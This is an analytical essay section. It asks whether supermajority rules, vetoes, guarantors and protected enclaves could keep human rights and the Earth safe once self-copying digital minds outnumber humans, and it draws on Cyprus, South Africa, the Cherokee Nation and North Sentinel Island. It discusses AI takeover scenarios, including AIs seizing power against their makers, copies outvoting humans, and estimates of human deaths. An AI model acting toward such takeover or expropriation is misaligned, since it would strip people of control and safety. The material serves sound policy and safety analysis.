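The rule guarantees each state as many senators as any other, but it does not limit the number of states, and Congress can admit new ones by ordinary majority. Each of the original thirteen states had 2 of 26 votes, or 7.7%, and now has 2 of 100. If digital minds could copy themselves and keep adding delegations to a legislature, a guaranteed human delegation's share of the votes would shrink in the same way without anyone breaking the rule. Humans would need a guaranteed fraction of the votes or a veto. They would also have to protect the powers of their chamber,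 since Britain's lords kept their seats in 1911 but lost their veto.

### How fast copies could pass a threshold

A supermajority rule, which requires more than half the votes, protects a minority only if it stays large enough to block. Suppose there are H human voters and D digital ones, each with one vote, and that the two groups vote against each other. Digital voters reach a share t of the total when:

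D = Ht/(1 − t)

With 8 billion human voters (counting everyone alive, for simplicity), this gives the following figures.

| Share of votes needed | Digital voters needed | Doublings after reaching half | Extra time if they double once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 billion | 0 | None |
| Two thirds | 16 billion | 1 | 1 year |
| Three quarters | 24 billion | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 90% | 72 billion | 3.2 | 3 years 2 months |
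| 99% | 792 billion | 6.6 | 6 years 8 months |

Once digital minds equalled humans in number, a three-quarters rule would protect humans for fewer than two further doublings of the digital population, or about seven weeks if it doubled every month. Raising the threshold to 99% would add only another five months. White Zimbabweans did not face this danger because births could not have changed the electorate so quickly. Limits on copying, or rules that make copies share a vote, could slow the process, but lawmakers would have to entrench them too.

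The calculation assumes that digital minds all vote the same way. If only a share s of them want to remove human rights, and every human opposes it, they need:

D = Ht/(s − t)

Under a three-quarters rule, 24 billion digital voters are enough if they are unanimous. If 90% of them agree, it takes 40 billion, and if 80% agree, 120 billion. If 75% or fewer agree, no number is enough. A supermajority rule could therefore protect humans for a long time if digital minds disagreed about expropriation, but hardly at all if they were copies of one mind. Supporters of expropriation could also copy themselves faster than opponents, which would raise the share of digital voters in favour as well as their total number.

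A group veto does not weaken as the other group grows. If a change to human rights needs the consent of most human voters, just over 4 billion humans can block it whether there are 8 billion digital minds or 8 trillion. A digital majority would have to persuade or bribe humans, change the legal definition of a human, or ignore the veto.

### Vetoes and guarantors in Cyprus

The settlement that made Cyprus independent from Britain in 1960 combined group vetoes, unamendable clauses and foreign guarantors. Turkish Cypriots were about 18% of the population, and Greek Cypriots were most of the rest. The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots 15 of the 50 seats in parliament and a vice-president who could veto decisions on defence and foreign affairs. Any law on taxes, elections or town councils needed a majority of the members from each community. Nobody could amend the basic articles. Britain, Greece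 and Turkey guaranteed the settlement in a treaty, and each had the right to act alone to restore it if joint action proved impossible.

The minority used its vetoes. In 1961 Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew the tax laws because they thought the government was too slow to give them the separate town councils and public jobs that the constitution promised. Greek Cypriots complained that a fifth of the population could stop the state from raising money. The constitutional court, whose presiding judge was a neutral German, ruled in 1963 that both sides had acted unlawfully over the councils. President Makarios had already indicated that he would not accept a ruling against him, and the judge resigned.

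In November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments, including an end to the vice-president's veto and the separate majorities. Fighting broke out in December, a little over three years after independence. Turkish Cypriots left the government, saying they were forced out, and about 25,000 fled their homes. The Greek Cypriots went on governing and passed laws without the members whose consent they needed, so the veto had no effect.

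The guarantors did not restore the constitution, and Greece and Turkey each supported their own side. In 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup against Makarios, and Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. Its army has occupied more than a third of the island ever since. Turkish Cypriots gained physical safety there, but the invasion drove well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots from their homes and left the island divided.

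Humans would struggle to find even a guarantor like Turkey, which was far stronger than the majority on Cyprus and had its own reasons to care about the minority. They would have to hope that some powerful group of digital minds gained something from defending them and did not demand too much in return.

A veto over taxes and budgets also creates enemies, so humans might be safer with a veto over only laws affecting their own bodies, homes and basic income. Digital minds could then govern everything else without human consent. This narrower veto would leave humans exposed to losses from other laws, such as a general land tax, but digital minds would have less reason to abolish it.

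### South Africa's property clause

South Africa's white minority also gave up power while it owned most of the farmland, but under a more flexible property clause with no expiry date. Whites are about 7% of the population, and a 2017 government audit found they held 72% of individually owned farmland. As in Zimbabwe, earlier governments had reserved most of the country for whites by law, in South Africa's case starting in 1913.

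Section 25 of South Africa's 1996 constitution lets the state expropriate property in the public interest, expressly including land reform. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and a court must weigh the market price alongside how the owner acquired the property, how they use it and how much the state has invested in it. The clause thus recognises the majority's grievance and gives the government a lawful way to act on it, but it gives owners weaker protection than Zimbabwe's farmers had in the 1980s.

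To change section 25, the government needs two thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 of 400 votes, and the support of six of the nine provinces. In 2021 the ruling African National Congress (ANC) tried to add an explicit statement that compensation could be nothing, but the amendment failed with 204 votes in favour and 145 against. The Democratic Alliance (DA), which has the support of most white voters, opposed it. So did the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), who thought it too weak because they wanted the state to take custody of all land. The ANC and EFF together held 274 seats, enough for a two-thirds majority, so the amendment failed partly because two parties that both wanted to weaken white owners' protection disagreed about how far to go.

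The government then pursued part of the same aim through ordinary law. President Cyril Ramaphosa assented to the Expropriation Act in December 2024, according to Ngcukaitobi's *Expropriation Act* (2025), although most news reports say he signed it in January 2025, when the government published it. *Expropriation Act, 2024* (Government Gazette, 2025) lists cases in which it may be just to pay nothing for expropriated land. One is when the owner leaves the land unused and holds it mainly to profit from its rising price. Many human landowners in a digital majority could fit that description, since they might have no better use for a field than to hold it until a data-centre company wants to buy it.

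The act has not taken effect because it needs a further proclamation from the president. Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* reports that he had not issued it by June 2026. The DA, now part of the governing coalition, and several campaign groups are challenging the act in court. Three judges in Cape Town heard the case over five days in August 2026 and had not ruled by early October. Hawker (2026), in *Unpacked*, sets out each side's arguments.

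President Ramaphosa's lawyers argue that South Africa's constitution already allows zero compensation in some circumstances, so the Expropriation Act adds no new power (Briefly News' *Ramaphosa's Legal Team Defends Expropriation Act in Western Cape High Court*). If the judges agree, the failed 2021 amendment was unnecessary. An entrenched clause that uses words like "just" leaves much of its meaning to later judges.

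The two sides also disagree about whether the state may go ahead with an expropriation while the owner appeals against the compensation, according to Business Day's *Is the right court hearing the DA’s land act fight?* (2026). The state's side fears that appeals could delay public projects, and fast digital minds would have even less patience with appeals by humans.

White South Africans have kept most of their farms through 32 years of majority rule, while white farmers in Zimbabwe kept theirs for only 20. Competing parties and independent courts probably explain more of this difference than the wording of the property clause does. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating land that squatters had occupied, because the city had no legal power to expropriate it and was trying to avoid an earlier court order (Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's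 land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order*). Zimbabwe's judges were still making similar rulings in 2000, a few months before the government forced out their chief justice.

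## Protected territory: the Cherokee Nation and North Sentinel Island

White Zimbabweans and South Africans lived among the majority and relied on its laws. A minority can also ask for an enclave, a territory that the stronger group agrees not to enter or use. For humans, the enclave might be the whole Earth, with digital minds taking everything else. Moravec and Hanson both thought machines would leave people much of the planet for a while, because the machines would prefer space or a few crowded cities.

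The online essay *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes a permanent commitment, made while humans are still in charge, to reserve the Earth or the solar system for humans only. It argues that people who fear for their lives cannot think clearly about what should fill the rest of the universe, and that a safe home would remove the fear. Reserving one star system would give up little, since there may be a septillion others.

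### How cheap it would be to spare the Earth

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth blocks only a small disc of that light. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million km), the share it receives is:

πR²/(4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Digital minds that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose only 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy.

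Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, replied in 2024 that the small size of a sacrifice is no reason to make it. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. The stranger could not get $77 by selling him a biscuit either, since Arnault can buy biscuits for less elsewhere. Humans who hoped to trade their work for sunlight would have the same problem.

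The comparison is slightly unfair to Arnault. Eight billion strangers could make the same request, and paying them all would cost over $600 billion, whereas there is only one Earth, although obsolete digital minds might also want reserves. Arnault also gives to charity, though to causes he chooses. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds. However large the solar system is, somebody has to want the Earth to survive.

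Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees that completely indifferent AIs would probably destroy us, but doubts that they would be completely indifferent. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting animals they will never see. Nobody designed humans to care about weaker creatures, yet most of us do a little. AIs might too, if they learn from human writing and people reward them for treating humans well.

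Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, answers that an AI's slight concern for humans could take many forms, few of which would leave humans as they are. People who love nature might redesign it to stop animals suffering. An AI that was slightly fond of humans might likewise prefer an improved version of them.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs seized power against their makers' wishes, there is an 85% chance they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and suffices is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68%. But he also expects many deaths during the takeover itself, and thinks that overall about half of humanity would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning still put the chance of even a small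 motive at no more than 10% to 15%. Both figures are guesses, and nobody has data that could settle the question.

### Delay, heat and rivals

Digital minds that spared the Earth would probably lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. They would start out here, and they could build faster if they did not have to protect the air and oceans. Greenblatt thinks protecting them would delay the digital minds by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each year the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range. Minds that plan billions of years ahead would therefore lose almost nothing from a month's delay.

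A month's delay could badly set back a group of digital minds that has a rival. Suppose two equally large groups both double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to spare the Earth. The other group is then twice as large, and the share of the group that paused has fallen from a half to a third. Unless both agree to wait, each has a strong reason not to. Greenblatt counts such a race among the cases in which slight concern for humans would fail to protect them, along with AIs that are very impatient or that never get round to acting on a tiny preference.

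Heat is a more immediate danger than the loss of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. If waste heat rises to Q watts per square metre, their simple model gives a warming of:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q/0.7S)^(1/4) − 1]

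Here T is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), and 0.7 is the share of sunlight the Earth absorbs. A warming of 12°C could make large parts of the planet too hot for people. That would take a Q of about 42, or roughly a thousand times today's waste heat. Energy use would reach that level in 350 years if it grew by 2% a year, or in ten months if it doubled every month.

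A border around one country or continent could not keep this heat out, so an enclave on Earth would need a limit on energy use across the entire planet. Digital minds could add less heat by using sunlight that already falls on Earth, but that supply is limited, and beaming in more from space would warm the planet again. Their heavy industry would therefore have to move off Earth.

Leaving humans alone might also be dangerous for an AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than guarding against whatever they make next. Carl Shulman replies that several AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with keeping that human alive.

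If Shulman is right, the enclave would be affordable, but its residents would live under constant guard and with limits on what they could build. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two versions of such an arrangement imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. In one, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating a rival. In the other, a "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals.

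### The Cherokee Nation and Georgia

In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land in the Southeast that they had not given up. The treaty let them punish any American who settled there without permission. It also offered them farming tools, because American leaders hoped that Cherokees who farmed would need less land.

Many Cherokees took up the offer. By 1830 they had ploughs, mills, schools, courts and a constitution modelled on the American one. They printed a newspaper in a script that Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, had completed in 1821. Some ran cotton plantations, and together they enslaved about 1,600 Black people by 1835.

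This made the Cherokees harder to move, and Georgia wanted them gone. In 1802 the federal government had promised the state that it would buy the Native land there as soon as it could do so peacefully, but the Cherokees' 1827 constitution declared their borders permanent. Georgia responded by extending its laws over their territory and barring Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. In 1829 news of gold on Cherokee land brought in thousands of miners.

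The Cherokees held about 8 million acres, which was less than 1% of the United States but included more than a tenth of Georgia. The country would have lost very little by leaving them alone. Most of the loss would have fallen on Georgians who wanted farms and gold, and who cared about getting them far more than other Americans cared about keeping the promise.

In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokees' case against Georgia because it did not consider them a foreign state. The next year it heard an appeal from Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, the court ruled that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

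Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. Legally he did not yet have to act, since the court could take no further step until its next session. By then Worcester had dropped his case and Georgia's governor had released him. But Jackson had already shown that he would side with Georgia, whose settlers, unlike the Cherokees, could vote. In 1830, at the governor's request, he withdrew federal soldiers who were removing miners from Cherokee land.

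In 1835 a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed a treaty that gave up the whole territory for $5 million and land in the west. That came to about 63 cents an acre, half the minimum price for federal public land. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15. With 46 senators voting, 31 was the minimum for the required two-thirds majority.

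Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838 and held them in camps before sending them west. Elizur Butler, a missionary doctor who had gone to prison with Worcester, estimated that more than 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey, about a quarter of those who were moved. This rough estimate is still the usual figure.

About a thousand Cherokees stayed in the mountains of North Carolina. Their land was steep, and few settlers wanted it. A white merchant whom they had adopted as a boy bought some of it for them in his own name. Their descendants still live there.

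### The second Cherokee territory

The 1835 treaty promised that no state would ever include the new Cherokee land, in what is now Oklahoma, without the Cherokees' consent. This promise lasted longer, mainly because few outsiders wanted the land at first. Railways arrived in the 1870s and settlers followed, many as tenants of Native landowners. By 1890 outsiders outnumbered Native people in the territory by more than two to one, and they wanted land titles, schools and a government they could vote for.

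Congress gave them what they wanted. In 1898 it abolished the tribal courts and ordered the division of the land into private plots, about 110 acres for each Cherokee. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe whenever it chose. In 1907 Congress made the territory part of the new state of Oklahoma. Most of the plots soon passed to white owners through sales, fraud and guardians like those who robbed the Osage.

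In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the neighbouring Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Oklahoma's courts applied the same reasoning to the Cherokees in 2021. The state therefore lost the power to prosecute Native people for crimes on these reservations, and the tribes and the federal government took over those cases. The rulings returned no land to the tribes. In 2022, after one justice in the majority had died, the court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people who commit crimes against Native people on the reservations. Congress can still abolish the reservations by passing a law that clearly does so.

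The Cherokee Nation survived all this and now has more than 450,000 citizens. Its old treaties became useful again because its members had become American citizens, could vote, and could argue in courts whose rulings the government by then obeyed.

### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese have far less power than the Cherokees had, but they have kept their land. They live by hunting, fishing and gathering on a forested island in the Bay of Bengal that covers about 60 square kilometres and belongs to India. AFP's *Inde* (2026) puts their number at 50 to 150. Outsiders do not know their language or even what they call themselves.

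India made North Sentinel Island a tribal reserve in 1956. The Express Tribune reports that nobody may come within five kilometres of it, while Outlook Traveller gives the limit as five nautical miles (about nine kilometres). The main purpose is to keep out disease. Survival International, a campaign group quoted in Adevărul's *Avertismentul antropologului care a contactat un trib izolat din India*, says the islanders probably have no immunity to measles or flu, and that contact with outsiders cut other Andaman peoples' numbers by as much as 99%.

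The islanders also defend the border themselves. One of them fired arrows at a helicopter that came to check on them after the 2004 tsunami. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. Police arrested the fishermen, but CTV News reports that nobody recovered Chau's body or investigated his death, because the law forbids anyone to visit the island.

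Outsiders can still reach North Sentinel Island. In March 2025, Mykhailo Polyakov, a 24-year-old American, landed there from an inflatable boat and left a can of cola and a coconut on the beach (Hauser and Kumar, 2025, *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe’s island*). He had blown a whistle offshore for about an hour without attracting either the islanders or a patrol. Hotel staff had stopped him during an earlier attempt, according to DW. This time, police arrested him only after he returned. He spent 25 days in jail, paid a fine of about €150 and was deported, a light penalty for an act that could have infected the whole population.

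The anthropologist Anstice Justin, who took part in official visits to the island between 1986 and 2004, told AFP that strict isolation can't last when people compete online to be the first to land. He wants the government to resume carefully organised contact. Survival International replies that the islanders have made clear they don't want contact. The local police chief also expects more intruders, but the government has so far kept its policy of watching from a distance.

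India protects the Sentinelese even though they have nothing to trade and could not hurt India, which is some evidence for Christiano's view. The island makes up about 1/55,000 of India's land, a share roughly 40,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

People protected in this way may also have little influence over the rules that protect them. The Sentinelese do not vote and have never agreed to any treaty. In 2018, to encourage tourism, India dropped one of the permits that foreigners needed to visit 29 islands, including North Sentinel. Other rules still kept visitors away, but if the government had dropped those too, the Sentinelese would not have known until visitors arrived.

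### The Jarawa and the Shompen

The same Indian law protects other peoples nearby, whose land is more useful to outsiders. The Jarawa, who number about 400, have a reserve on the main Andaman islands, and a highway runs through it. India's Supreme Court ordered that stretch closed in 2002, but the local government kept it open, and tourists used it to look at the Jarawa. As in Georgia, officials ignored a court ruling in favor of the weaker group.

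Great Nicobar, at the southern end of the archipelago, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. It is home to a few hundred Shompen and a larger group, the Nicobarese. AFP reports that work has begun there on a port, an airport and housing. Planners expect the island's population to grow from about 8,000 to about 350,000 over thirty years. The government has removed land from the tribal reserve to make room. Nicobarese leaders at first agreed to the project, then withdrew their consent in 2022, saying officials had not told them that it would take their ancestral land. The Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders, have hardly any way to object.

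Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that badly informed welfare policies are undermining the tribes' ability to support themselves. People who come to depend on delivered food are easier to relocate.

### When an enclave lasts

| Enclave | Value of the land to outsiders | Who guards the border | Can the residents appeal? |
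|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees in the Southeast | High, for cotton and gold | A government that answered to the settlers | They won in court, but nobody enforced the ruling |
| Cherokees in Oklahoma | Low at first, then high | The same government | Yes, but they won only after losing most of the land |
| North Sentinel | Low | Indian patrols and the islanders' arrows | No, though campaigners speak for them |
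| Shompen on Great Nicobar | High, for a port | The government that is building the port | Hardly |

The value of the land seems to matter most in whether a weaker group keeps it. India has one law protecting all its island tribes, but enforces it best on the land it has least interest in using. The Cherokees had far better legal representation than the Sentinelese and still lost their land, except for the few who lived on poor mountain land and stayed. Slight concern for a weaker group may be enough to protect its land when nobody else badly wants it, but has often failed to protect land that others did want.

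The Earth would be very valuable to digital minds at first, because all their factories would be here. If they later moved into space, it might become less valuable to them, more like North Sentinel. But the Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so minds that wanted building material rather than sunlight would not consider it negligible. A mining group that ran short of metal might want it as much as Georgians wanted the gold on Cherokee land.

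A guarantee is also weak if the guards, or the people they answer to, would gain from breaking it. Letting outsiders settle inside the territory can create that problem later, as it did in Oklahoma. This is a reason for the humans-only rule in *Sanctuary for Humans*. An enclave that admitted digital minds as workers or tenants might soon contain more of them than humans. But keeping them all out would mean giving up most of what they could offer, including medicine and protection against other digital minds.

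An appeal helps only if someone with enough force will act on it. The surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians petitioned Queen Victoria from Flinders Island, but this did not return their land. Humans could at least explain what was happening to them, which the Sentinelese cannot do, and might find allies among digital minds that had no use for the Earth.

Rivalry among the digital minds could also keep them out of human territory. The Antarctic Treaty has kept armies and new territorial claims off a whole continent since 1961, and a later agreement bans mining there. One reason is that each country would rather leave Antarctica alone than see a rival take it. The ice also makes Antarctica expensive to exploit, so the prospect of large profits has not yet tested the treaty.
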